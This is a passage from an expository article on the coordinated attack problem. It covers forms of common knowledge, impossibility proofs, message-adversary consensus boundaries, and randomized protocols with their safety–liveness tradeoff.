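| eventual, C^◇ | X = E^◇(*p* ∩ X) | if either acts, the other also acts at some time |
| timestamped, C^T | X = E^T(*p* ∩ X) | each acts when their own clock reads *T* |

R2 and D2 have common knowledge within an interval of ε as soon as R2 sends *m*. Generals in their position could attack within ε of each other if A attacked on sending the message and B on receiving it. They could halve the maximum gap if A waited ε/2 before attacking, because B would then attack either ε/2 before A or ε/2 after.

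If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, the generals can still gain eventual common knowledge. A sends the message and attacks, and B attacks when the message arrives. But Halpern and Moses show that such messages cannot create common knowledge within an interval, however long, so the generals cannot guarantee any limit on the time between their attacks.

To illustrate timestamped common knowledge, suppose messages arrive within ε of being sent and the two clocks differ by at most δ. R2 sends a message at *t*_S by its own clock, and writes in it both that time and that the message will have arrived by *T* = *t*_S + ε + δ on both clocks. When each clock reads *T*, its owner knows that R2 sent the message and that the other knows or will know this at *T* by its own clock. Generals who attacked at *T*, each by their own clock, would attack at most δ apart. Halpern and Moses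 think this notion often suits computer protocols best, since many proceed in numbered phases that do not end at the same instant everywhere. The phase number serves as the clock reading.

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If the clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is the same as ordinary common knowledge at time *T*. If they are always within ε of each other, it implies common knowledge within an interval of ε. If each clock merely reads *T* at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

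These weaker forms lack some familiar properties of knowledge. A statement can be common knowledge within an interval even after it has stopped being true. Just after dawn, for example, there is a short interval in which everyone has known at one moment that dawn had not yet broken and at a later moment that it had.

### Lost messages again

The generals can achieve the weaker forms of coordination if every message arrives, but not even the weakest if messages can be lost. Halpern and Moses prove in Proposition 10 that neither general ever attacks under any protocol guaranteeing that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. This assumes, as before, that the generals do not attack if no message arrives.

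The last-message argument needs only a small change. If the last message to arrive before the later of the two attacks is lost, along with every message after it, the sender of that last message still attacks, so the protocol requires the other general to attack eventually too. Repeating this step leads to an attack in a run with no deliveries. The extra time doesn't help the other general, because no more messages arrive.

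Halpern and Moses give the proof in terms of knowledge. Let *q* be the event that at least one general has started to attack. A general who attacks knows *q*, and knows that the other will eventually attack and so know *q* too. So *q* is eventual common knowledge whenever a general attacks. But in a run where no message arrives, *q* is always false, so it is never eventual common knowledge. By their Theorem 9, if an event is never eventual common knowledge in such a run, it never is in any other run with the same start and clock readings. The theorem also holds for common knowledge within an interval, so the generals cannot guarantee that they will attack within an hour of each other either.

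Theorem 9 is weaker than Theorem 5, the corresponding result for ordinary common knowledge, which is an "if and only if" statement. Messages that get through can prevent common knowledge within an interval. Suppose R2 and D2 have perfectly matched clocks and each sends "OK" at time 0. At each later hour *k*, each sends another "OK" only if it has received *k* of them so far. If one of R2's messages does not arrive within the hour, D2 notices and stops sending, and an hour later R2 notices that D2 has stopped. So as soon as a message fails, the failure is common knowledge within an interval of one hour. If every message arrives on time, there is no failure, so this common knowledge never arises. Two sentries following this protocol could agree to abandon their posts when communication failed, and they would leave no more than an hour apart.

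### Why the infinite list is not enough

Defining common knowledge as a greatest fixed point is equivalent to defining it as an infinite list of levels, but the corresponding definitions of eventual common knowledge are not equivalent. Suppose the night never ends, every messenger arrives, and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. Let *p* be the event that A is in favour of attacking. After *k* deliveries the generals have level-*k* mutual knowledge of *p*, so every level holds at some time. "Everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know … that *p*" is therefore true for any number of repetitions.

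Yet *p* is never eventual common knowledge on this night. Theorem 9 rules it out because B would never have learned *p* if no message had arrived. The fixed-point equation requires B to know, at some single time, that *p* is eventual common knowledge. But only finitely many messages have arrived by any given time, and B cannot rule out that the enemy will catch all the rest.

With ordinary knowledge, a general who knows every item on an infinite list knows them all at once. But a general who will *eventually* know each item may never know them all at the same time. Similarly, on an endless night each hour will eventually pass, but there will never be a time when all of them have passed.

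The generals need the fixed point because everything an attack requires must already hold when a general attacks. Levels of knowledge that they will reach one after another do not guarantee this.

The two definitions of common knowledge within an interval can differ when time is continuous, as Halpern and Moses treat it, because infinitely many conditions can each hold at some time within one second without ever all holding at once. The definitions agree when time is measured in whole steps, as Fagin and colleagues measure it.

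### Acting as if there were common knowledge

Halpern and Moses's second reply to the paradox is that people can sometimes safely act as if they had common knowledge. To make this precise, they consider rules that assign beliefs to each participant according to that participant's history. Such a rule is *internally knowledge consistent* if there is a subset of the system's runs, R′, such that all the beliefs are true in R′ and every history a participant can have in the full system also occurs in R′. So no participant ever observes anything that rules out the actual run being in R′.

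R2 and D2 can safely believe in this sense that *m* always arrives at once. Let R′ contain only the runs in which it does. R2's history does not depend on when *m* arrives, and whenever D2 receives *m*, R2 could have sent it at that moment. R2 can therefore believe that the sending of *m* is common knowledge as soon as it sends *m*, and D2 can believe the same as soon as it receives *m*. R2 may be wrong about what D2 knows for up to ε seconds, but it will never find out. Halpern and Moses compare this interval to the "window of vulnerability" in a distributed database, when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not. Processors that act during that window may fail to coordinate.

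However, a belief can be unsafe to act on even if nobody can ever see evidence against it. Suppose A sends the plan once, B never replies, and the enemy may catch the messenger. Let R′ contain the runs in which the messenger arrives and the run in which A has no plan. If the enemy catches the messenger, A sees the same things as if the messenger had arrived, and B sees the same things as if A had no plan. A could then believe all night that B has the plan, and attack alone at dawn.

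Fagin and colleagues propose a test that catches this. One decides what the participants must achieve, then checks whether they still achieve it in a more detailed model. In a simple model of the muddy children, everyone hears each statement at the same moment. In a more detailed one, each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process a statement, and the time varies from child to child. Suppose a child who sees *k* muddy faces answers no to the first *k* questions and yes from then on. As long as no child hears another's answer before giving their own, this rule gives the right answers in both models, so one can use the simple model and treat the father's statement as common knowledge. If the children had to answer at the same instant, the simple model would be misleading. By the same test, the generals cannot assume that messengers always arrive, because in the more detailed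 model their protocol would break the rule against attacking alone.

### Changing the definition

Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the ordinary definition of common knowledge is flawed because it builds in simultaneity. They instead define common knowledge relative to an event in each person's history, such as sending or receiving a message. In their sense, a message is common knowledge if the sender, when sending it, knows that the receiver, when receiving it, will know that the sender knew its content when sending it, and so on without end. When nothing changes over time, their definition agrees with the ordinary one.

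A note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge in this sense even if the flight takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. The two events only need to *co-occur*, meaning that in every run either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. Fagin and colleagues require the same of eventually coordinated actions.

Gonczarowski and Moses apply the definition to two generals who want to attack at sundown if conditions are favourable. Each must start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be favourable and sends an emissary, who is certain to reach the other in one to two hours. Neither has an accurate clock, but both can recognise noon and sundown. Under the ordinary definition, they do not have common knowledge of the conditions until sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, they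 have it when the emissary leaves and when he arrives, so the sender can start preparing at his departure and the recipient at his arrival.

This explains coordination when delivery is certain and only its timing is in doubt. It does not help the two generals in the original story, because the enemy can catch the messenger and a message that is sent may never arrive.

### Attesting and deferring

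*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which agents can reverse their decisions, whereas a general cannot take back an attack. Several scientists receive evidence in separate labs and are not allowed to communicate. At each stage, each scientist either *attests* that a hypothesis *P* is true or *defers* judgement. Scientist *i* may change their mind at most *n*_i times after first attesting. Only the answer each scientist finally settles on counts. Settling on *attest* is a disaster if *P* is false or if any colleague does not also settle on it, just as attacking alone is a disaster for a general.

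A protocol solves this problem if it meets three conditions:

- **Validity.** Nobody settles on attesting *P* when *P* is false.
- **Agreement.** In every possible outcome, everyone settles on the same answer.
- **Nontriviality.** In at least one possible outcome, everyone settles on attesting *P*.

A protocol's *success set* is the set of outcomes in which everyone settles on attesting *P*. An event is *verifiable* for a scientist if, whenever it holds, the scientist eventually receives evidence that establishes it. A scientist who is not allowed to retract can attest once a verifiable event O₀ is established. A scientist allowed one change of mind can also defer for good if evidence then establishes a narrower verifiable event O₁, and so settles on attesting in exactly the outcomes in O₀ but not in O₁. Each further change of mind allows one more event, nested inside the last. By Namachivayam's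 theorem, a set of outcomes is the success set of some protocol if and only if it is not empty, *P* is true throughout it, and every scientist *i* can pick it out in this way with *n*_i + 1 nested events.

One of Namachivayam's examples has three outcomes, with *P* true in outcomes 1 and 3. Alice sees nothing in outcome 1, one result in outcome 2, and that result followed by another in outcome 3. Bob sees a result only in outcome 2. Bob can attest *P* from the start and defer if his result appears, which takes one change of mind. Alice has to attest at first, defer after one result and attest again after two. They can succeed whenever *P* is true if she may change her mind twice, but no protocol solves the problem if she may do so only once. This is because Bob cannot tell outcome 1 from outcome 3, so they cannot settle for succeeding in just one of them.

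The handshake shows how the generals could benefit from being free to retract. Suppose again that the night never ends, that rides take exactly an hour, and that both generals have accurate clocks. Let *P* be the event that A sent the plan. A attests *P* on sending the plan and B on receiving it, and each defers permanently as soon as an expected message fails to arrive. If the enemy ever catches a messenger, both generals soon defer. If every messenger arrives, both attest forever. In either case they solve the problem, and each changes his mind at most once. But neither general ever knows that they have succeeded, so they could not use this protocol to attack at dawn.

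If only finitely many messages can arrive, even letting the generals retract their answers does not help. A general who can never tell two outcomes apart settles on the same answer in both, and the two generals must agree in every outcome. A chain of such pairs leads to the outcome in which A never had a plan, where *P* is false. If both generals attested *P* in any outcome, they would also attest it in that one.

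Namachivayam also connects success sets with a form of common knowledge. *P can become common inductive knowledge* in the largest set of outcomes in which *P* is always true and everyone can always reach a stable, justified and true belief that the outcome is in the set. This set contains every success set. If it is not empty, there are finitely many possible outcomes, and the scientists may change their minds often enough, then some protocol succeeds in every outcome in the set. In the example with Alice and Bob, the set consists of outcomes 1 and 3 whether Alice may change her mind once or twice, but a protocol can succeed in these outcomes only if she may change it twice.

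## Which possible losses make agreement impossible

The proofs so far assume an enemy who can stop every messenger from some moment on. A weaker enemy might be able to catch only one messenger a day, or only one general's messengers. Only some of these enemies can still keep the generals from agreeing.

To compare the possible losses, suppose that each general sends one messenger a day, that the two set out at the same time, and that a messenger who gets through arrives the same day. The generals now face a task that computer scientists call *consensus*. Each again starts with 0 (against attacking) or 1 (in favour), and after finitely many days both must have decided on the same value. If they start with the same value, they must decide on that one. This is easier than attacking at the same moment, because the generals need not decide on the same day.

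### Updating a model with possible losses

*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies how knowledge changes when something happens. One starts with a model of what everyone knows, lists the events that might happen, and combines the two into a new model. Velázquez, Castañeda and Rosenblueth (2021), in *Communication Pattern Models*, introduce the method with a version of the generals' problem. A prefers to attack either at dawn or at noon, and B does not know which. A sends a messenger to tell B. Each of the two original outcomes can combine with the messenger's arrival or with his loss, which gives four new outcomes:

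(dawn, arrives) —A— (dawn, lost) —B— (noon, lost) —A— (noon, arrives)

A cannot tell whether the messenger arrived, and if he did not, B cannot tell dawn from noon.

The links come from a general rule. After the update, a general cannot distinguish two outcomes if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The general could not distinguish the original outcomes before the update.
2. The general hears from the same people in both.
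3. None of those people could distinguish the original outcomes either.

The third condition lets B learn the content of a message. When the messenger arrives, B can tell dawn from noon because A could. Older update models lack this condition, so they need a separate event for each thing the message might say. If A had ten possible hours, these models would need eleven events, one for each hour and one for the loss. With the third condition, two events are always enough.

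A *communication graph* represents one round of messages, with an arrow from each sender to each person the message reaches. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) defines a *communication pattern* as the set of graphs that might occur. In *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022), Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues stress that such a pattern leaves out what the messages say. In these models, everyone always passes on everything they have learned so far. This favours the generals, so if they cannot agree by sending full reports, they cannot agree by sending shorter ones.

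### One day of messages

When both generals send a messenger, there are four possible outcomes: both arrive, only A's arrives, only B's arrives, or neither does. A notices only whether B's messenger arrives, and B notices only whether A's does. The four outcomes therefore form a ring:

both —A— only B's —B— neither —A— only A's —B— both

If the enemy can never catch both messengers on the same day, "neither" drops out and the ring becomes a path:

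only A's —B— both —A— only B's

The path is still connected, so the generals do not have common knowledge of which messengers arrived. If A's messenger always arrives, "only B's" is also ruled out. His arrival is then common knowledge because it occurs in both remaining outcomes, but B still cannot tell whether B's own messenger arrived. If instead the messengers always both arrive or both fail, only "both" and "neither" remain. No link joins these two outcomes, so whichever occurs is common knowledge, as with a beacon that is visible from both camps or from neither.

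We need to include the starting values to see what this means for agreement. If at least one messenger always arrives, the following chain connects a case where both generals start with 0 to one where both start with 1.

| A's value | B's value | Messengers that arrive | Who cannot tell this from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | only A's | |
| 0 | 1 | only A's | A |
| 0 | 1 | both | B |
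| 0 | 1 | only B's | A |
| 1 | 1 | only B's | B |

In the first row, both generals must decide on 0. A sees the same thing in the second row, so A decides on 0 there too, and B must agree. Repeating this reasoning row by row shows that both generals decide on 0 in the last row. But both started with 1 in that row, so they must decide on 1, which is a contradiction. One day of messages is therefore not enough for agreement.

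If the enemy can catch both messengers every day, the chain is shorter. A general who never hears anything has to decide on the value they started with, because the other may have started with the same one. So if A started with 0, B started with 1, and neither hears anything, they disagree. Godard and Perdereau (2021), in *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*, consider this case too obvious to explain why the problem became famous. They think the interesting cases are those in which the enemy's options are limited.

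If A's messengers always get through, the fourth row drops out and the chain breaks. The model splits into two parts, one for each of A's starting values, and the generals can decide on A's value. *Topological Characterization of Consensus in Distributed Systems* (2019) proves that, for any number of participants, consensus is possible exactly when each connected part of the model has some participant whose starting value always reaches everyone else.

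### The path grows threefold each day

More days do not help the generals agree if the only restriction on the enemy is that at least one messenger arrives each day. Each outcome of the first day can continue in three ways, so there are nine outcomes after two days.

| First day | Second day | Who cannot tell this from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| only A's | only A's | |
| only A's | both | B |
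| only A's | only B's | A |
| both | only B's | B |
| both | both | A |
| both | only A's | B |
| only B's | only A's | A |
| only B's | both | B |
| only B's | only B's | A |

The path stays connected because a general who cannot tell two outcomes apart after one day may hear nothing the next. For example, B cannot tell "only A's" from "both" after the first day. If only B's messenger arrives on the second day, B still cannot tell them apart, so the third row connects to the fourth.

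Godard and Perdereau prove that after *r* days the 3^*r* outcomes form a single path of this kind, in which A's and B's links alternate. After ten days, the path contains 59,049 outcomes. The starting values connect the ends of these paths as before, so the generals cannot reach agreement within any fixed number of days.

### Points and edges

In *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum (2018) draw these models with a point for each local state of a general and an edge for each outcome, joining A's state to B's. If A cannot tell two outcomes apart, their edges meet at one of A's points. With three people, each outcome is a triangle. Two triangles share a corner when one person cannot tell the outcomes apart, and a side when two people cannot. Such a drawing is a *simplicial complex*, a collection of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional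 counterparts that includes every corner and side of each shape in it.

Before any messages, each general has one of two possible states, starting with 0 or starting with 1. These four states are the corners of a square, and the four combinations of starting values are its edges. If at least one messenger arrives, a day of messages divides each edge into three. Let the edge on which A started with 0 and B with 1 have length 1, with A's end at position 0.

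| Position | State at that point |
|---|---|
| 0 | A has heard nothing |
| 1/3 | B has heard from A |
| 2/3 | A has heard from B |
| 1 | B has heard nothing |

The first third of the edge is the outcome "only A's", the middle third is "both", and the last third is "only B's". A second day divides each third into three again, but the square stays connected however many days pass.

A general's decision depends only on their local state, so a decision rule assigns 0 or 1 to each point. For the generals to agree, both ends of every edge must have the same number, so the number cannot change along a path. But the number must be 0 on the side of the square where both generals started with 0, and 1 on the opposite side. Since the square is connected, some edge must have a 0 at one end and a 1 at the other, and the generals disagree in that outcome.

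Goubault and colleagues also prove this in terms of knowledge. If the generals could solve consensus, whenever they decided on 0 they would have common knowledge that at least one of them had started with 0. But every outcome is connected by a path to one in which both started with 1, so they never have this common knowledge. Making a decision cannot give them this knowledge, because they learn nothing new about the starting values by doing so. The proof works for any connected model, however the generals communicate.

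A long path does help if the generals only need to come close to agreement. Suppose each may choose any fraction between 0 and 1. After one day of messages, each can choose the position of their own point on the edge. Their choices then differ by 1/3, and after *r* days by 1/3^*r*. Goubault and colleagues show that with enough rounds, participants can bring their choices as close together as they like. There is no option between attack and retreat, but generals who toss coins can change the probability of attacking gradually along the path.

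### Weaker enemies

Godard and Perdereau work out how quickly the generals can reach consensus against various enemies.

| Messengers the enemy can catch | Days needed for consensus |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| only those of one general, and both generals know whose | 1 |
| only those of one general, but the generals do not know whose | 2 |
| the same, but after the first capture he catches all of that general's later messengers | 2 |
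| at most one a day | impossible |
| any | impossible |

The two-day cases show how a restriction can break the path. On the first day, the enemy can catch either messenger but not both, so the three outcomes form the usual path and one day is not enough. But the enemy cannot catch A's messenger on one day and B's on the other, which removes two of the table's nine rows. This splits the path into three pieces, one for each outcome of the first day. After two days, the generals therefore have common knowledge of what happened on the first day. They can agree on B's value if the enemy caught A's first messenger, and on A's value otherwise.

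### The exact boundary

An enemy who can catch at most one messenger a day prevents consensus, but some further restrictions on him would make it possible. To state exactly which ones, we need to consider infinitely many days. A *scenario* is an infinite record of which messengers arrive each day. Each further day of a scenario corresponds to a shorter edge within the previous one, and these edges shrink to a single number from 0 to 1. That number is 0 if only A's messengers ever arrive, 1 if only B's ever arrive, and 1/2 if every messenger arrives.

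Tristan Fevat and Emmanuel Godard proved the exact result in 2011, and Godard and Perdereau later gave a second, geometric proof. Suppose the enemy never catches both messengers on the same day. He can prevent consensus if and only if all of the following are possible:

- every *fair* scenario, meaning one in which infinitely many of A's messengers and infinitely many of B's arrive;
- the scenario in which only A's messengers ever arrive;
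- the scenario in which only B's messengers ever arrive;
- at least one scenario from each *special pair*, which consists of two scenarios that one of the generals can never tell apart.

In the geometric version, each possible scenario is a point on each of the four sides of the square, and consensus is possible exactly when these points do not form a connected shape. Excluding a single scenario can be enough to make consensus possible, because it removes one point from each side and so breaks the square into pieces.

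Suppose we exclude only the scenario in which none of B's messengers ever arrives. B can then decide on its own value at once, and A can wait for a messenger from B and decide on the same value.

More surprisingly, the generals can also agree if we exclude only the scenario in which every messenger always arrives. The enemy may catch one messenger on any day, but must catch at least one at some point. Godard and Perdereau give an algorithm that covers all the solvable cases, but a simpler rule is enough here. Each general sends their starting value every day until the first day they hear nothing, and then stops sending. Suppose the first messenger the enemy catches is B's, on day *r*. A hears nothing that day and stops. B hears from A on day *r*, because the enemy never catches both messengers on the same day, but hears nothing the next day.

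The generals' first silent days are therefore one day apart, so one is odd and the other is even. Both generals decide on A's value if A's first silent day is odd, and on B's value if it is even. Each can tell which case applies from their own first silent day. A general who hears nothing on the first day decides on their own value, and one whose first silent day comes later has already learned the other's value. If no messenger were ever lost, neither general would ever decide, so we have to exclude that scenario.

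Godard and Perdereau's algorithm represents positions on the edge as numbers from 0 to 1. A starts at 0 and B at 1, and each general sends their current number along with their starting value. A general who hears nothing keeps their number, and one who hears from the other moves two-thirds of the way towards the number received. Each waits until their number is clearly to one side of an excluded scenario's point. Both then decide on A's value if they are on the side nearer 0, and on B's if they are on the side nearer 1.

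For an example on the other side of the boundary, consider this special pair:

- On the first day only A's messenger arrives, and from then on only B's do.
- On the first day both messengers arrive, and from then on only B's do.

In both scenarios, B hears from A on the first day and never again, so B never learns whether B's own first messenger arrived. Both scenarios have the number 1/3, so excluding only the second does not remove the point. In the first scenario, B must still decide after finitely many days, and by then B has seen exactly what B would have seen in the second. The opening days of the second scenario remain possible, because the enemy could still let one of A's later messengers through. B's decision must therefore be the same on both sides of 1/3, and consensus remains impossible. If we exclude both scenarios, the point disappears and the generals can agree.

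This example also contradicted a general theorem that Gafni, Kuznetsov and Manolescu published in 2014, which implied that excluding any one scenario would make consensus possible. Godard and Perdereau pointed out that this fails for special pairs, and Gafni and his colleagues confirmed that the theorem needed an extra condition.

There are infinitely many special pairs, and one can keep excluding one scenario from each without making consensus possible. So there is no single smallest set of scenarios that prevents consensus.

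### The same decision on different days

Consensus does not always let the generals attack at the same moment. Under the rule based on odd and even days, if A first hears nothing on the third day, B's first day without a message may be the second or the fourth, so A does not know whether B has already decided.

Setting a later attack date does not help, because the enemy may let messengers through for any length of time before catching one. After *r* days, all 3^*r* outcomes remain possible, and the path still connects them. If both generals attacked on a certain day in one outcome, the links would imply that they attacked on that day in every outcome, including those in which both initially opposed attacking.

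The generals can attack together if they are sure to reach consensus by a fixed day. For instance, when only one general's messengers are at risk, both generals have decided by the end of the second day, even if they did not know at first whose messengers were in danger. If they decide to attack, they can both do so at dawn on the third day. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) proves when such a deadline exists. The numbers of the possible scenarios must leave a whole interval between 0 and 1 empty, whereas a single missing point can be enough for consensus without a deadline. In the two-day case, no possible scenario has a number between 2/9 and 1/3. When we exclude only the scenario in which every messenger arrives, only the point 1/2 is missing, so the generals can agree but cannot set a day by which they will have done so.

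## Random choices and a small chance of attacking alone

Generals who accept a small chance that one of them attacks alone can fix the hour of the attack in advance, even if the enemy can catch every messenger. To keep that chance small against such an enemy, they have to toss coins. Under a deterministic protocol, the starting values and the captures determine what both generals do, so if one general attacks alone in some run, an enemy can guarantee that outcome by making the same captures. If the generals' decisions also depend on coins that the enemy cannot see, he can make a lone attack possible but not certain.

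### The task with coins

Varghese and Lynch (1992), in *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, introduced this version of the problem. The generals again start with 0 (against attacking) or 1 (in favour), and both send a messenger in each of *R* rounds. A protocol must meet three conditions:

- **Validity.** If either general starts with 0, both decide on 0. If both start with 1 and every message arrives, both decide on 1.
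- **Randomised agreement.** For any starting values and any captures, the probability that the generals decide differently is at most ε.
- **Termination.** Both generals decide at the end of round *R*.

Since both decide at the end of the same round, a general who decides on 1 can attack at once.

The probability in the agreement condition comes only from the generals' coin tosses. The protocol has to work for the worst choice of captures and starting values, so computer scientists imagine that the enemy picks both before anyone tosses a coin. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, calls this enemy an *oblivious adversary* because he cannot see what is going on.

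### A secret key

Varghese and Lynch's algorithm gives each general an *information level*, which starts at 0 and rises as messages arrive. For two generals it works as follows.

1. Before the first round, A draws a *key* at random from the numbers 1 to *R*, each equally likely, and includes it in every message.
2. Each message also contains the sender's starting value and current level.
3. A general who has heard from the other sets their own level to one more than the highest level the other has reported.
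4. After round *R*, a general attacks if they know the key, know that both started with 1, and have a level at least as high as the key. Otherwise they stay in camp.

If either general starts with 0, neither can know that both started with 1, so both stay in camp. If both start with 1 and every messenger arrives, both levels rise by one each round and end at *R*. No key is higher than *R*, so both attack.

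Now let *R* = 4, with both generals in favour, and suppose the enemy catches only A's first messenger.

| Round | Messengers that arrive | A's level afterwards | B's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only B's | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | both | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | both | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | both | 3 | 4 |

In round 1, A hears that B is at level 0 and moves to level 1. B hears nothing. In round 2, B's message still reports level 0, so A stays at 1, but B hears that A is at level 1 and moves to 2. In round 3, A hears that B is at level 2 and moves to 3, while B hears again that A is at level 1 and stays at 2. In the last round, B hears that A is at level 3 and moves to 4.

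If the key is 1, 2 or 3, both generals have reached it and attack. If the key is 4, only B attacks, so the chance of a lone attack is one in four.

No other pattern of captures gives the enemy a better chance. The two levels never differ by more than one, because a general at level *n* has heard that the other reached level *n* − 1, and levels never go down. If the final levels are equal, the generals agree whatever the key is. If they are *n* − 1 and *n*, the generals disagree only when the key is *n*, which has probability 1/*R*. If the enemy captures every messenger, both generals stay at level 0 and neither attacks.

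All this depends on keeping the key secret. Suppose the enemy finds the key on A's first messenger. After each round *k*, one general is at level *k* and the other is at *k* − 1 (see the table). So the enemy can let every messenger through up to and including the round whose number is the key, and catch every messenger after that. One general will then have reached the key while the other is one level short, so one is certain to attack alone. Almeida's *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (2013) criticises the model partly because it leaves out an interceptor who reads messages before deciding which to remove.

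### What the levels measure

In a 1996 textbook, Lynch informally described the algorithm as based on what the participants know about each other's starting values, what they know about each other's knowledge of those values, and so on. In June 2026, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum made this description precise. Let *V* be the event that the generals have the starting values they actually have. For *n* ≥ 1, a general has information level *n* if and only if that general knows E^(*n*−1)(*V*), which is mutual knowledge of the values at level *n* − 1, but does not know E^*n*(*V*).

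At level 1, a general has heard the other's starting value and so knows both values. At level 2, a general knows that the other has reached level 1, and so knows that both generals know them. Each further level adds one more "everyone knows".

A general at level *n* knows no more than this because the last level they heard of was *n* − 1, and the other general may have received nothing since. In that case the other general is still at level *n* − 1 and does not know E^(*n*−1)(*V*), so the first general cannot know E^*n*(*V*). In the run with one capture, A ends up knowing that the generals have level-2 mutual knowledge that both are in favour, and B ends up knowing that they have level 3.

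Lehnherr and Rajsbaum can therefore restate the decision rule without levels. If the key is *k*, a general attacks if they know the key and know that there is level-(*k* − 1) mutual knowledge that both are in favour. Both attack exactly when this mutual knowledge reaches level *k*.

If the protocol fixed in advance a finite level that was enough for an attack, the enemy could arrange for one general to know that they had reached it while the other did not. The algorithm also requires only a finite level, but it sets that level by coin tosses. The enemy can divide the generals at only one level in each run, and he must choose it without knowing which level the algorithm requires.

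Lehnherr and Rajsbaum model the enemy as a separate agent. They build the possible outcomes with the kind of update models used for lost messages, adding coin tosses before each round. The enemy cannot distinguish outcomes that differ only in the coins, and the model distributes probability over these outcomes. The generals assign no probability to anything the enemy might do.

### Why the risk cannot be smaller than 1/*R*

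Varghese and Lynch proved that no protocol can bring the risk below 1/(*R* + 1), which left a gap between this bound and the 1/*R* their algorithm achieves. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap by raising the bound to 1/*R*. With four rounds, the smallest possible risk is therefore 1/4, whereas the older bound left open the possibility of 1/5.

The proof tracks the probability of attacking along a chain of runs. If a general cannot tell two runs apart, that general attacks with the same probability in both. Within one run, the two generals' probabilities can differ by at most ε, because the chance that one attacks alone is at least the difference between them. For instance, if A attacks with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, then A attacks without B with probability at least 0.2.

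Here is a chain of this kind for *R* = 4. Both generals start with 1 in every run, and the enemy catches every messenger not listed.

| Run | Messengers that arrive | A attacks with probability | B attacks with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only A's in round 1 | 0 | at most ε |
| 2 | both in round 1, only B's in round 2 | at most 2ε | at most ε |
| 3 | both in rounds 1 and 2, only A's in round 3 | at most 2ε | at most 3ε |
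| 4 | both in rounds 1 to 3, only B's in round 4 | at most 4ε | at most 3ε |

In run 1, A hears nothing and cannot rule out that B started with 0. If B had, A would have to stay in camp, so A attacks with probability 0. B's probability can exceed A's by at most ε, so it is at most ε. In run 2, B has again received only A's first message, so B's probability is still at most ε, and A's is at most 2ε. The same argument, alternating between the generals, adds ε to the bound with each run, so A's probability in run 4 is at most 4ε. But in run 4 A receives every message that B sends and cannot tell this run from one in which every messenger arrives, where A must attack with certainty. So 4ε ≥ 1. With *R* rounds, the chain has *R* runs and gives *R*ε ≥ 1.

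The algorithm uses all of the allowed chance of attacking alone. The generals' probabilities of attacking are 0 and 1/4 in run 1, 1/4 and 1/2 in run 2, and so on up to 1.

Aspnes gives a version of the older proof that uses information levels to show that a general at level *n* attacks with probability at most (*n* + 1)ε. This bound allows a general who has heard nothing to attack with probability ε, on the grounds that the other general might have started with 0 and also heard nothing, and would then have to stay in camp. But under the validity condition, a single 0 keeps both generals in camp, so a general who has heard nothing must attack with probability 0, which lowers the bound by ε.

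The saving disappears if one objection is no longer enough to stop the attack. In the version Almeida presents, the generals must stay in camp only when both start with 0. A general in favour who hears nothing may then attack with probability ε, and the argument gives only 1/(*R* + 1).

Reducing the risk to 1 per cent therefore takes 100 rounds. If each round lasts an hour, the generals need more than four days to reach that level, and over a century to reach one in a million.

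The generals cannot avoid the bound by drawing the key from a wider range. Suppose they have four rounds and A draws a key from 1 to 100. The risk of a lone attack falls to 1 per cent, but both levels reach only 4 even if every messenger arrives, so the generals then attack only 4 per cent of the time. The chain shows that no protocol can do better, because the probability of an attack when every messenger arrives is at most *R* times the permitted risk. This is the tradeoff in Varghese and Lynch's title, between *safety* (here, that nobody attacks alone) and *liveness* (that the generals do attack when they can).

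### If some messenger always arrives

The risk can be far smaller if at least one messenger gets through in every round. The 3^*R* outcomes then form the familiar path. At each end, one general has heard nothing and so must stay in camp. In the middle outcome, every messenger arrives and both generals must attack. The probability of attacking must therefore rise from 0 to 1 over about half the path, by at most ε within each outcome. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum conclude that the risk is at least *c*/3^*R* for some constant *c*.

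With two generals, exactly (3^*R* − 1)/2 outcomes lie between either end of the path and the middle outcome, so the risk is at least 2/(3^*R* − 1). A secret key can achieve this minimum. General A draws the key from 1 to (3^*R* − 1)/2, and each general compares it with the number of steps from their own position on the path to the nearer end. In any outcome the two numbers of steps differ by at most one, so again only one key can divide the generals. Four rounds reduce the risk to 1 in 40, and five to 1 in 121.

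An enemy who can catch both messengers in the same round spoils this, because the outcome "neither" directly joins the two ends of each round's path. Getting from no deliveries to full delivery then takes only *R* steps.

### Messengers lost at random

Almeida also objects that the worst-case enemy is too pessimistic a model of ordinary message loss, since the algorithm has to work even if nothing is delivered. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) instead assumes that losses are random. Each messenger arrives with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, independently of the others. The generals know *p* but never learn directly whether their own messengers arrived. They no longer need coins, because the losses supply the randomness.

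The task here is consensus. Generals who start with the same value must decide on it, even if they hear nothing, so they can disagree only when one starts with 0 and the other with 1. For a single round, Fraigniaud and colleagues give two rules:

- **Agreed meeting point.** A general who hears that the other has a different value decides on a value fixed in advance, say 1. Otherwise they keep their own. This fails only if the general who started with 0 hears nothing, which has probability *q*.
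- **Flip value.** A general who hears a different value adopts it. This works if exactly one messenger arrives. If neither arrives, both keep their values, and if both arrive, the generals swap values and still disagree. The probability of failure is *p*² + *q*².

The meeting point is better when more than half of the messengers arrive, and flipping is better when fewer do. When there are more rounds, the generals repeat the better rule, starting each round with their decisions from the previous one. After *R* rounds, the probability that they disagree is at most the smaller of *q* and *p*² + *q*², raised to the power *R*.

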